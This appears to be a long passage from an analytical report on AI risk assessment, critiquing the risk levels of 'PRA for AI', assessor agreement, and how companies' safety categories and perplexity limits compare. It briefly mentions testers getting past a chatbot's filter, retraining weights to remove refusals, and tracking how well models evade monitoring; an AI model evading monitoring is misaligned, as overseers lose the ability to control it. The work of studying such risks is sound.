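The typical figures also show that the steps between levels are unequal, so most arithmetic on the levels is invalid. Moving up one level means roughly a tenfold increase in expected deaths near the bottom of the scale, about 25-fold in the middle, and about 90-fold at the top.

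Averaging levels can hide large differences in risk. If one system has scenarios at levels 3 and 7 and another has two scenarios at level 5, both average 5, but the typical figures give about 16,000 expected deaths for the first system and about 60 for the second. Ratios of levels are also misleading, because level 6 is typically more than 17,000 times as risky as level 3, not twice as risky.

Subtracting one level from another would not measure how much risk was removed, even if every step multiplied risk by the same factor. If each level meant exactly ten times the risk of the one below, a fall from 5 to 4 would remove ten times as many expected deaths as a fall from 4 to 3, although each is a fall of one level.

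Engineers have long had this problem with the risk priority number, which they use in failure modes and effects analysis. They score each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three scores. Suppose one failure scores 10, 2 and 3, and another scores 4, 4 and 4. The products are 60 and 64, so the second failure gets priority. By Stevens's test, a ranking based on ordinal scores should stay the same under any change that preserves the order of the scores, such as adding one to each. But adding one changes the products to 132 and 125 and gives the first failure priority, so the ranking depends on the arbitrary choice of where the numbers start.

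Krisper also objects that this number's severity scale puts annoyances, failures of secondary functions, failures of primary functions and failures of safety in a single ranking, and that good detection can reduce the number sharply without making the hazard any less severe.

Multiplied scores also cause problems in the oil industry, according to a review by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel that JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) summarises. The reviewers searched a database of petroleum engineering papers and found 527 that mentioned risk matrices. They excluded papers that were published before 2000, didn't both recommend and demonstrate a matrix, or repeated an example, which left 30.

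In a review of thirty papers, most coloured their risk matrices inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. Five of the papers used descending scores, where 1 is the worst, and the rest used ascending scores. This choice alone can change a ranking. Suppose each scale has five bands. Risk A is in the top likelihood band and the bottom severity band, and risk B is in the middle likelihood band and the second-lowest severity band. With ascending scores, multiplying likelihood by severity gives 5 for A and 6 for B, so B ranks higher. With descending scores, the products are 5 and 12, and A ranks higher because a smaller product means a more urgent risk.

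PRA for AI avoids this flaw because assessors look levels up in a table instead of multiplying band numbers. But it shares another flaw that the reviewers found, which is that small changes to the width of the bands can rearrange the priorities. If the first five severity bands were equally wide, each spanning a factor of about 55, the scenario with 25 deaths would drop from HSL-2 to HSL-1, while the one with 3 million deaths would stay in HSL-4. Both scenarios would then be at level 4, so they would tie instead of being ranked in reverse order.

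Some arithmetic on band numbers is valid. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, a guidance page for defence projects, describes a shipping matrix in which users add a frequency number to a severity number. When every band is the same number of times larger than the one before, the band numbers behave like logarithms, so adding them is like multiplying frequency by severity, and the sum is a rough logarithm of the risk. This doesn't work for PRA for AI, because its severity bands get wider as they go up. Its pairs whose band numbers add up to 9 have levels ranging from 4 to 7.

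Krisper lists 24 problems, spread over five phases of an assessment, from choosing the factors to making a decision. Some of them also affect fully quantitative assessments, as Krisper acknowledges. For example, assessors can forget an important factor or choose two that are correlated. The objection more specific to risk matrices is that turning quantities into ranks discards the information that arithmetic needs. Krisper concludes that people should avoid risk matrices altogether and use fully quantitative methods, such as the one Krisper's own research group is developing.

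### The case for using levels anyway

Cox doesn't go that far, and recommends using matrices "with caution, and only with careful explanations of embedded judgments". Talbot (2023), a risk practitioner, quotes this advice with approval in *Yet another article about risk matrices*. Talbot accepts most of the mathematical findings but thinks the critics studied badly designed matrices in isolation. In practice, Talbot says, a competent assessor writes precise descriptions of the risks, gathers statistics and expert opinion, and may use a matrix only at the end to set rough priorities. Multiplying scores is a mistake, but it is easy to fix.

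PRA for AI fits this description fairly well. Its assessors write out each scenario and record their reasoning, so a reader can see why they chose a level. But there is little evidence that matrices help. Talbot points out that many successful organisations use them, but successful organisations also do many things that don't contribute to their success. JPT reports that Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel looked for published scientific studies showing that matrices improve decisions about risk and found none.

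Wisakanto and colleagues argue instead that exact probabilities for unprecedented events give a false impression of precision. Nobody knows the probability of the hospital attack well enough to tell 0.0012 from 0.002. Broad bands make this uncertainty obvious and save assessors from working out an error margin for every estimate.

This is a good argument for bands, but a weaker one for combining two bands into a level. A reader who knows that the hospital attack is LL-6 and HSL-3 can work out that it has between 0.7 and 400 expected deaths, but the range is 0.2 to 5,000 for a reader who knows only that it is at level 5. Bands can also hide uncertainty. The estimate for this attack is so close to a boundary that a small error could change its level, but the report card would show only a 5. The UK Ministry of Defence suggests drawing error bars on the matrix, which would show this uncertainty.

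The strongest case for levels is that they are good enough for sorting. In its guidance, the UK Ministry of Defence recommends using a matrix early in a project as a "coarse sift" to find the issues that need detailed analysis. It warns that when each band spans a factor of ten, risk varies by a factor of 100 within a single cell. A matrix can therefore show large differences but not fine detail. In PRA for AI, the factor is at least 200 in most cells because the severity bands are wider.

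Teams can still use the levels to sort scenarios, despite the overlap in expected deaths, if the cutoff is low enough. No scenario at level 4 or below has more than 350 expected deaths, so a team that wants to examine every scenario above that figure can take everything from level 5 up and miss none. It will also examine some scenarios with only 0.2 expected deaths, which wastes time but does no other harm. The levels are less reliable for ranking, because a team that can examine only its three worst scenarios could easily pick the wrong three.

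Sorting risks into levels becomes riskier when a lot depends on which side of a boundary a risk falls. Krisper gives an example from car safety, where moving a borderline hazard down one grade can halve the effort of developing the product. Weather services face a similar problem when they use matrices to decide which warnings to issue. Taggart and Wilke (2025), of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, acknowledge in *Warnings based on risk matrices* that the results can be perverse, and they propose a more coherent way to use matrices for warnings.

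### What a gap between two levels tells a reader

A one-level gap is weak evidence of how any two particular scenarios compare. A typical level 5 scenario has about 25 times as many expected deaths as a typical level 4 scenario, but in a given pair, the level 5 scenario could have anywhere from 1,750 times fewer expected deaths to 500,000 times more.

Those extremes are rare. Suppose that every cell at a given level is equally common and that every position within a cell is equally likely on a logarithmic scale. For levels 4 to 7, the scenario one level higher is then the smaller risk in about 11 to 15 per cent of pairs. This falls to about 1 per cent with a gap of two levels and to fewer than 1 in 1,000 with a gap of three. It remains possible with a gap of three because a scenario at level 4 can have 300 expected deaths and one at level 7 can have 100.

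When two levels differ by four or more, the higher one always means more expected deaths. This is true only because the likelihood scale doesn't cover probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion. If assessors put those probabilities into LL-1, a 1 in 10 billion chance of 500 million deaths gets level 6, with 0.05 expected deaths, while a 1 in 110,000 chance of 35,000 deaths gets level 2, with about 0.3.

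Talbot expects most risks in an assessment to fall in the middle of the matrix, because organisations have usually dealt with the likely disasters already and don't record the trivial risks. If AI assessments follow this pattern, most comparisons will be between scenarios only one or two levels apart.

A reader who can see the bands should use them instead of the levels. If one scenario is in a higher band for both likelihood and severity, it has more expected deaths, whatever the gap between the levels. If each scenario is higher on one scale, the reader can compare the ranges of expected deaths. For the pair with 3 million and 25 deaths, the bands give 0.4 to 350 expected deaths and 0.2 to 70. These ranges overlap, so the order is uncertain, although the levels make it look settled.

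All these figures hold only if the assessors chose the right bands. Cox warns that assessors may disagree about the bands, and that different users can give opposite ratings to the same risks.

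## Whether different assessors reach the same level

A risk level should depend on the AI system, not on who scored it. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022) makes it a condition of any good risk metric that the value stays the same if the system hasn't changed, whoever measures it. A level in PRA for AI can fail this condition in several ways. Suppose the right level for the hospital attack is 5.

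- Two teams could give it different levels, such as 5 and 6. This is a lack of agreement.
- One team could give it a 5 in January and a 6 in October, with no new evidence. This is a lack of consistency over time.
- Every team could give it a 4 every time. This is a lack of accuracy.

Nobody has a long enough record of AI-assisted hospital attacks to test directly whether an estimate of 1 in 830 is accurate, so most of the useful evidence is about agreement and consistency. If assessors disagree, at least one of them is wrong, though they can also agree on a wrong answer.

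Teams can also agree on a level by accident. If one team puts the hospital attack at LL-6 and HSL-3 and another puts it at LL-5 and HSL-4, they disagree on both bands but both get level 5. Elsewhere in the table, a difference of one band on each scale can change the level by three. For example, LL-2 with HSL-3 gives level 1, while LL-3 with HSL-4 gives level 4. A good test of agreement would compare the bands as well as the levels.

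### How to measure agreement

The percentage of scenarios to which two assessors give the same level can be a misleading measure of agreement. If each assessor put 90 per cent of scenarios at level 5 and chose which ones at random, they would match more than 80 per cent of the time. The percentage also counts a difference of one level the same as a difference of four.

Weighted kappa corrects both problems:

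weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the quadratic version, disagreement is the average squared gap between the two scores, so large gaps count for much more than small ones.

For example, two assessors score 20 scenarios, and each puts 5 at level 4, 10 at level 5 and 5 at level 6. They match on 14 scenarios and differ by one level on the other 6, so the average squared gap is 6 ÷ 20 = 0.3. If they had assigned the same levels at random, they would have differed by one level half the time and by two levels an eighth of the time. The average squared gap would have been 0.5 × 1 + 0.125 × 4 = 1, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.3 ÷ 1 = 0.7. The linear version uses the gaps without squaring them and gives 0.6.

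### People scoring the same software flaws

Security analysts rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which works much like a risk level. An analyst answers eight multiple-choice questions about a flaw, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10 and a severity band from "none" to "critical". CVSS measures only severity, not risk, but it also relies on people to apply written definitions in the same way.

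Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users to score four flaws each. One question is whether a flaw affects anything beyond the vulnerable component. For all five flaws on which the researchers compared answers, about 60 per cent of users said no and 40 per cent said yes. Agreement between users was 0.04 to 0.08, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

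Some of these disagreements were about definitions rather than facts. For example, a malicious PDF arrives over the network but does its damage when someone opens it on their own computer, and assessors disagreed about whether this was a network attack or a local one. About 60 per cent said local. That is the official answer, but the guidance is scattered across several documents.

Nine months later, 59 of the users scored two of the same flaws again, along with two new ones as distractors. Of these users, 68 per cent changed the severity band of at least one flaw. Of the 118 repeat scores, 51 (43 per cent) were in a different band from the original score. 27 of these were higher and 24 were lower, so the users had not simply become stricter or more lenient.

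These figures probably overstate the problem for CVSS as a whole. Wunder and colleagues chose questions that experts had already called troublesome, and for the repeat test they favoured flaws that participants had disagreed about the first time. But the flaws were of common types, and most participants said they often rated similar ones at work.

The researchers also tested accuracy, using the official examples as an answer key. Users with more years of CVSS experience were no more accurate, but those who consulted the documentation while scoring were. About 30 per cent of participants had never read it. One participant described picking an answer arbitrarily to force a low score. An assessor who has the risk level table could similarly decide on a level first and then choose bands that produce it.

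PRA for AI requires much more work than CVSS, where a typical assessment takes five minutes. The extra effort may prevent careless errors, but PRA assessors have to judge events that have never happened, while CVSS users can examine a real flaw.

### Tests of rubrics for AI

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether assessors using PRA for AI agree with each other. Researchers have tested agreement on several other rubrics for AI, and the results vary widely.

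*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) reports a test in which two assessors scored 30 security controls on a scale from 0 to 3. Assessors score such controls by inspecting evidence such as configuration files and scan reports. The two gave the same score 60 per cent of the time and were within one point of each other 96.7 per cent of the time. Weighted kappa was 0.58 with linear weights and 0.73 with quadratic weights.

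*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) examines threats to a system that lets AI agents make payments. After seeing two worked examples, eight raters scored threats using a system related to CVSS but designed for AI. Pairs of raters chose the same severity band 92.3 per cent of the time. This is impressive, but the figure is not corrected for chance agreement, which is high when most threats fall in the same few bands. In the researchers' own scoring, 40 of the catalogue's 48 threats never reached the "high" band.

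Agreement was far worse in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), where three raters judged AI responses about mental health. Only 27 per cent of the variation in scores came from real differences between the responses (the intraclass correlation). The rest came from disagreement between raters and measurement error. The raters disagreed most on the items with the highest stakes. Their disagreement was systematic because they had different ideas of good clinical practice, so more careful scoring would not remove it.

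Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, tried their rubric on two real systems and interviewed six experts. This is useful evidence on whether people can use the rubric, but not on whether two assessors would reach the same rating.

Assessors seem to agree more when they check something they can see than when they rely on their own idea of what is dangerous. PRA for AI requires both. An assessor can look up how often testers got past the chatbot's filter, but has to judge how likely an extortion group is to try. I expect agreement on PRA's levels to fall somewhere between these results, but only a direct test could show where.

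### Experts given the same evidence

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tested a judgement much closer to those in PRA for AI. They asked cybersecurity experts for the probability that a criminal group would succeed in creating malware with an AI model's help, given that the probability without AI was 25 per cent. The experts gave an estimate for each of five hacking puzzles, supposing each time that the puzzle was the hardest of the five the model could solve.

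The experts worked in two groups. For each puzzle, they made individual estimates, discussed them for five minutes within their group, and estimated again. Seven experts finished, and the researchers dropped two who had misread the question.

For the hardest puzzle, the three remaining experts in one group gave final estimates of 70, 70 and 75 per cent, while the two in the other group both gave 38 per cent. The first group thought many criminals lack technical skill, so a model this capable would help them a great deal. The second group thought the puzzles were too tidy to provide much evidence about real malware, which involves many connected problems.

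The wide likelihood bands in PRA for AI would hide much of this gap. The first group's average is about 1.9 times the second's. If two teams differed by this much on only one step, they would end up in different bands a little over a quarter of the time, assuming that estimates are spread evenly within each tenfold band on a logarithmic scale. But if one team's estimates were 1.9 times as high on each of four steps, its final estimate would be about 13 times as high, which would always change the band.

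### Whether the remedies work

Wisakanto and colleagues use three main tools to bring assessors together: bands with reference examples, the division of scenarios into steps, and structured discussion.

Likelihood bands with stated odds prevent the misunderstandings that vague words cause. In 1951, US intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. Even with stated odds, assessors can still disagree about which odds are right.

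The evidence that concrete reference points help assessors agree is encouraging but indirect. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), AI models judged medical answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.53 to 0.71 for categories with explicit cues in the wording, such as dosages, but only 0.19 to 0.31 for categories that needed clinical judgement, such as overconfidence. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) also reports that narrow items tied to specific behaviour were more reproducible than several broad ratings. In both cases, though, the narrow items may simply have been easier to judge.

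Revising a rubric may also improve agreement. In *Will It Teach as Intended?* (2026), a study of educational chatbots, weighted kappa between human and AI raters rose from 0.81 to 0.88 after the researchers refined the score descriptions. They changed the AI's instructions at the same time, so the refined descriptions may not account for the whole increase.

Reference examples can also make people agree on the wrong answer, as the workbook's misplaced dice and card examples could.

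There is less evidence that dividing a scenario into steps improves agreement. Murray and colleagues asked about a single step and still got two very different answers. They didn't compare this with estimates for a whole scenario, which might have varied even more. Their experts also asked how strong the victim's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once. Two people can't be sure they are estimating the same thing unless the step is described in detail.

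Murray and colleagues structured their discussions using the IDEA protocol, which is related to the Delphi technique that PRA for AI adapts. The discussions are meant to clear up ambiguity and share evidence without forcing a consensus. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the same protocol to reduce overconfidence and has experts give a range as well as a best guess.

Discussion can correct misunderstandings. On the easiest puzzle, one of Murray and colleagues' experts started with an estimate of 75 per cent, while the other two in the group were at about 25. After five minutes of discussion, that expert's estimate fell to 30. But on the hardest puzzle, discussion did not narrow the gap between the groups, which was about 33 percentage points beforehand and 34 afterwards. People who talk to one another tend to converge, so agreement within a team is weak evidence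 that another team would reach the same level.

### The cost of keeping the highest estimate

The IDEA protocol combines the final estimates mathematically, for example by averaging them. PRA for AI keeps the highest estimate, to avoid underestimating a risk. If each of five assessors independently has a 20 per cent chance of scoring a scenario one level too high, the highest estimate has a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of being too high, because one such error is enough. The median, or middle estimate, is too high only if at least three assessors make the error.

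| Assessors | Chance that the highest estimate is too high | Chance that the median is too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 10% |
| 5 | 67% | 6% |

The rule does make underestimates rare. If each assessor also had a 20 per cent chance of scoring too low, the highest estimate would be too low only when all five were, or about once in 3,000 scenarios. Accepting more false alarms in return may be worthwhile when a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm.

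However, this trade-off is a bad one for comparisons. Suppose one company uses a single assessor and another uses five, and both score a scenario whose true level is 5. The company with five assessors, despite being more careful, would report a higher level than the other 54 per cent of the time and a lower level only 7 per cent of the time.

In practice, the errors would not be independent, because members of a team share evidence and discuss their estimates. If all five assessors made the same errors, the team would overshoot only 20 per cent of the time, the same as a single assessor. The figure for a real team is probably between 20 and 67 per cent.

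The bias grows when the workbook takes the highest level across scenarios. If a system has ten scenarios that all belong at level 5, even a lone assessor with independent errors would give at least one of them a 6 about 89 per cent of the time, and that 6 would become the system's headline figure. The report card describes the team, so readers can allow for the team's size. Developers could also publish every assessor's estimate, or at least the median beside the maximum.

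### Whether readers understand the result in the same way

Even if assessors agree on a level, readers may interpret it differently. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments with 2,699 people in total. The experiments used matrices modelled on the UK's National Risk Register, a government list of threats to the country. Each likelihood band in these matrices covers probabilities five times as high as the band before it.

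In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw two flood risks, either in one of three matrix designs or in a short paragraph of text. They answered basic questions, such as which risk was more likely, and harder ones that required noticing that the steps were unequal. For example, they had to say which of two risks had fallen more after the local government took action. The second experiment also tested different labels for the bands.

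The matrices did not always work better than plain text. People understood them better when the labels grew with the quantities (1, 5, 25, 125, 625) than when the labels ran from 1 to 5. Making the cells larger towards the high-risk corner also seemed to help, but less.

PRA for AI numbers its levels from 0 to 9, although each step typically multiplies expected deaths by ten or more. The participants, who were members of the public, found this style of labelling harder to understand, but experts may struggle with it too. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in which 56 per cent correctly interpreted graphs with logarithmic scales, compared with 93 per cent for ordinary graphs.

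### Disagreements that readers can trace

Wisakanto and colleagues concede that their levels may not be perfectly reproducible, but argue that the written reasoning still makes an assessment useful. If two teams reach different levels, they can compare their logs and find the step where they diverged. Experts who reviewed the framework also suggested that assessors do calibration exercises before they begin, which would give its developers a chance to measure how closely assessors agree.

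The malware study supports this reply. The two groups' reasons showed that they disagreed about whether success at puzzles carries over to real attacks, so Murray and colleagues could recommend tests that resemble real attacks more closely. They could not have worked out what to test from the figures of 72 and 38 per cent alone.

But finding the source of a disagreement doesn't show which level is right. It also helps only people who can read both logs, and companies may withhold details that would help attackers. A reader who sees only a level 5 for one model and a level 6 for another can't tell whether the difference comes from the models or the assessors.

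## Comparing different AI systems

Two teams with identical judgement can still give the same system different risk levels if they assess it under different conditions. This is most likely when the teams work for rival companies, because nobody requires them to use the same conditions.

### What two assessments must share

The table below starts from the hospital attack, which got level 5, and changes one condition at a time. All the figures are fictional.

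| Condition | First team | Second team | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric version (for an attack that costs $100 billion) | HSL-4 starts at $40 billion, as printed | HSL-4 starts at $400 billion, as corrected | 6 and 5 |
| Time frame | One year | Ten years | 5 and 6 |
| Number of users | 1 million | 20 million, with 20 times as many extortion groups | 5 and 6 |
| Effort at drawing out abilities | Tests for weeks and puts the chance that the chatbot can find the flaw at 0.8 | Tests for an afternoon and puts it at 0.05 | 5 and 3 |
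| Safeguards | Ignores a filter that stops 98 per cent of attempts | Counts the filter | 5 and 3 |

The model is the same in every row, but the row on users is a special case because a chatbot with 20 times as many users probably does pose more risk. A regulator deciding which system to inspect first would want the levels to reflect that, while someone asking which model is more dangerous in itself would want both models scored for the same number of users.

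The form of deployment has to match too. A model with a web browser and a code editor can do things that the same model can't do in a plain chat window, so the risk level of one product is poor evidence about the risk of the other.

Assessors also often have different levels of access to the systems they compare. A team with the model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests and then test what it can do, while a team that can only send prompts has to get past the refusals first. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that restricted access can significantly reduce the quality of an assessment, particularly for closed commercial systems. It is hard to predict whether the resulting risk level will be too high or too low, because assessors with little access find fewer dangerous abilities, but cautious ones may choose a higher level because there is more they can't rule out.

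The two assessments should also be equally deep. If they aren't, PRA for AI still allows a partial comparison. For example, if one team used AML-110 and the other used AML-120, a reader can ignore the column for interactions between aspects in the AML-120 report card.

Readers who have the logs can correct some of the other mismatches. They can convert a ten-year likelihood into a one-year likelihood with simple arithmetic, and remove a filter from the calculation by replacing one factor. But if a team spent an afternoon looking for an ability that takes weeks to find, only more testing can correct the mismatch.

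Companies vary a great deal in how much effort they promise to put into drawing out a system's abilities, which researchers call elicitation. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. OpenAI scored 90 per cent for justifying the thoroughness of its elicitation methods, Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75 per cent, and five companies scored 0. These scores are for written commitments, and a company may test more or less thoroughly than its framework suggests.

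Published test results are also hard to compare. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) collected 22 model and system cards, the documents that developers publish about their models, and found that developers often test different things. Even when two developers report the same benchmark, they may use different versions of it, give the model different tools or let it reason for different lengths of time.

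### When neither system is safer

Suppose that two fictional systems, Alder and Birch, meet all these conditions. Their report cards show these levels for the six default dimensions:

| Dimension | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Social fabric erosion | 3 | 6 |
| Economic system unraveling | 4 | 4 |
| Critical infrastructure failure | 6 | 3 |
| Governance breakdown | 3 | 5 |
| Environmental breakdown | 2 | 2 |
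| Public health disintegration | 5 | 3 |

Alder and Birch both have a maximum level of 6. They have the same six levels in a different order, so any rule that ignores which dimension each level belongs to will rate them as equal. But an electricity regulator would worry more about Alder, and an election commission would worry more about Birch.

Calling one system safer overall requires judging how much lost public trust is as bad as a given power grid failure. The severity bands already contain one such judgement, because they put certain amounts of different harms in the same band. A reader who disagrees with that judgement can reasonably prefer one system to the other.

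One system is safer than another across the board only if its level is no higher on any dimension and lower on at least one. Suppose a third system, Cedar, matches Alder except that it gets 5 for infrastructure and 4 for public health. Cedar passes this test against Alder but fails it against Birch, which has a lower level for infrastructure. The test uses only the order of the levels, so it is valid on an ordinal scale. But Cedar is only one level lower than Alder on each of those two dimensions, and rank reversal could explain a gap that small.

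Such clear results may be uncommon. If there were no ties and the systems' order on each dimension were independent, one system would be lower on all six in only 1 in 32 comparisons (2 × 0.5⁶). The real figure is probably higher, because a more capable model tends to be more dangerous in several ways.

### Why the better-studied system can look worse

The headline figure is a maximum, so examining more scenarios tends to raise it and make a system look riskier. Suppose two teams assess identical copies of Alder, and each scenario they examine has an independent 2 per cent chance of being at level 7 or above. A team that examines 20 scenarios has a 33 per cent chance of finding at least one at that level, while a team that examines 200 has a 98 per cent chance.

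Real teams don't choose scenarios at random. Wisakanto and colleagues tell assessors to prioritise the most critical threats, so the first 20 scenarios should include many of the worst ones and the other 180 should matter less than in this example. But a team can't prioritise a threat it hasn't thought of, and Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

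More work on a single scenario can raise or lower its risk level. For example, good tests might show that a model can't find flaws in hospital software, which would lower the likelihood of the attack. But a wider search for scenarios can't lower the maximum, so a developer that wants a low figure has a reason to stop searching early.

The two teams could swap lists, so that each scores the scenarios that only the other had thought of. Both maximums would then cover the same possible harms. If the teams won't cooperate, a reader can at least count the entries in each tallied risk matrix and be suspicious of a low maximum that comes from a short list.

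### Why one company's "High" has no match at another

Since no completed PRA for AI assessment of a real system appears to be public, people who compare real systems often rely on the categories in companies' own safety frameworks. These are the main categories at three developers, as they defined them in 2025:

| Developer | Category | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High and Critical | Abilities that could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm (High) or create unprecedented new ones (Critical) |
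| Anthropic | AI Safety Levels, such as ASL-2 and ASL-3 | Sets of safeguards, with stricter ones for models that reach certain capability thresholds |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels | Abilities in particular fields that could lead to severe harm if the developer took no extra precautions |

Anthropic has since revised its policy and, as Stelling and colleagues note, removed its commitment to pause unilaterally.

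OpenAI's "High" describes what a model can do, while ASL-3 describes the protections around a model. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards without having established that the model had reached the threshold that requires them. Two months later, OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution. Each label therefore reflects the company's caution as well as the model's abilities.

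Google DeepMind's categories also describe abilities, but they don't match OpenAI's. DeepMind's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons depends on how much a model helps in certain reference scenarios. Its threshold for AI research depends on whether a model could substantially speed up AI development compared with historical rates. An outsider who wanted to apply these thresholds to an OpenAI model would need to know which scenarios and historical rates to use, and how large a speed-up counts as substantial.

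Expected harm could be used to compare AI systems from different companies if each company stated how much of it a risk category allows. Stelling and colleagues studied twelve companies, and all scored below 25 per cent on defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could verify. The companies' frameworks typically use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without specifying what qualifies.

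The most direct way to match two categories would be to test the same models under both frameworks. If exactly the models that scored High in cybersecurity on OpenAI's tests also reached Google DeepMind's threshold, the two would be equivalent in practice. Each company would have to share its tests or let outsiders run them.

### The case for common tiers

In *Risk Tiers* (2025), Caputo, Campos and colleagues argue that the industry should standardise its risk categories. Their memo, which Wisakanto co-wrote, came out of a meeting of experts at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They define a risk tier as a category of expected harm with responses set in advance. For example, a 1 per cent chance of a serious harm might be acceptable, while a 5 per cent chance of the same harm might prevent release.

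They have three objections to using capability tests as a substitute. A model with uneven abilities may be dangerous in an area the tests missed. The tests don't show how much harm would follow if safeguards failed, and they give only a lower limit on what a model can do.

Caputo and colleagues argue for common tiers mainly because society accepts risk from all AI companies at once. A government that wants to limit the total risk has to know how much each system contributes, which is difficult when companies use incompatible categories. Common tiers would also show whose safeguards work best. They acknowledge that the variety of approaches has encouraged experiments, and they want standards to leave room for more.

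They think cybersecurity is a good place to start. The field has established methods, organisations already report many attacks, and minor harms from AI will probably appear before major ones, which gives assessors data. The severity of a loss of control over AI is much harder to estimate. For risks that can't be quantified, they suggest tiers based on how much of a harmful scenario has occurred, or tiers based on capabilities if that isn't possible either. A regulator could then compare two companies' systems within cybersecurity, but a "dangerous" rating there would rest on different kinds of evidence from a "dangerous" rating for loss of control.

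The memo also suggests that governments supply some of the estimates, such as how capable malicious groups are. This would remove one source of disagreement between rival assessors. In the hospital example, two companies could use the same official figure for the chance that an extortion group tries such an attack, and would then only have to agree about their models and filters.

Caputo and colleagues propose safety buffers that put borderline systems in the higher tier, with wider buffers where measurements are less reliable. A developer could therefore get a borderline system into a lower tier by measuring its risk more precisely.

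The memo doesn't set the number of tiers or the cutoffs between them. It says these should depend on how much risk society will tolerate, and calls for public deliberation and government involvement in that decision.

### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a much simpler common measure, perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers use it to compare their models, and included OpenAI's own figures. Companies would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and wouldn't cross a limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models.

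To calculate perplexity, a computer gives the model a text and records the probability p that the model assigned to each fragment that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln(p), and

perplexity = e^loss.

Perplexity is 1 for a perfect predictor and 2 for a model that always gives two fragments equal probability. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

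This measure avoids disagreement between assessors, because anyone who runs the same model on the same text gets the same number. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls it an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also considers it a good candidate for one of the measures the industry needs.

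However, each company tests its models on its own private code, and one company's code may be easier to predict than another's, so the same loss can mean different things at different companies. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable, not their heights. A common limit would need a common test that no company had used for training.

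Perplexity also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Developers measure it after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, but before reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on tasks such as coding. Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, as oaoage reports them, show how much later training can matter. A lower loss means better prediction, and a higher score on Anthropic's index means a more capable model.

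| Model | Loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but very different scores. GPT-4.5 has a better loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but it is less capable than o1 and o3.

Kaplan also warns that developers could change a model's loss without changing its capabilities, for example by changing the format of the test. A limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

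Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved at about half the speed of the best models overall (likely range 35 to 75 per cent). If this holds elsewhere, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure the result would hold for closed models, especially if a cap left companies with no other way to improve.

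Outside organisations can offer a broader common scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index covers models from many developers and gives a margin of error for each. In Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro scores 154, with a range of about 151.5 to 158.4. Another model scoring 155 might therefore not be more capable, and a risk level without a margin of error wouldn't show that uncertainty.

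But these scales measure ability, not risk. Kaplan's alternative is broader because it would also track how well models can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research, but it would still need something like a scenario to connect those figures to harm.

### Marginal risk and its baselines

Some companies ask how much risk a new model adds to what is already there. The answer depends on the baseline. Suppose the chance of the hospital attack this year depends on the best AI available, as follows:

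- 2 in 10,000 with no AI
- 10 in 10,000 with the developer's last model
- 11 in 10,000 with a rival's current model
- 12 in 10,000 with the new model

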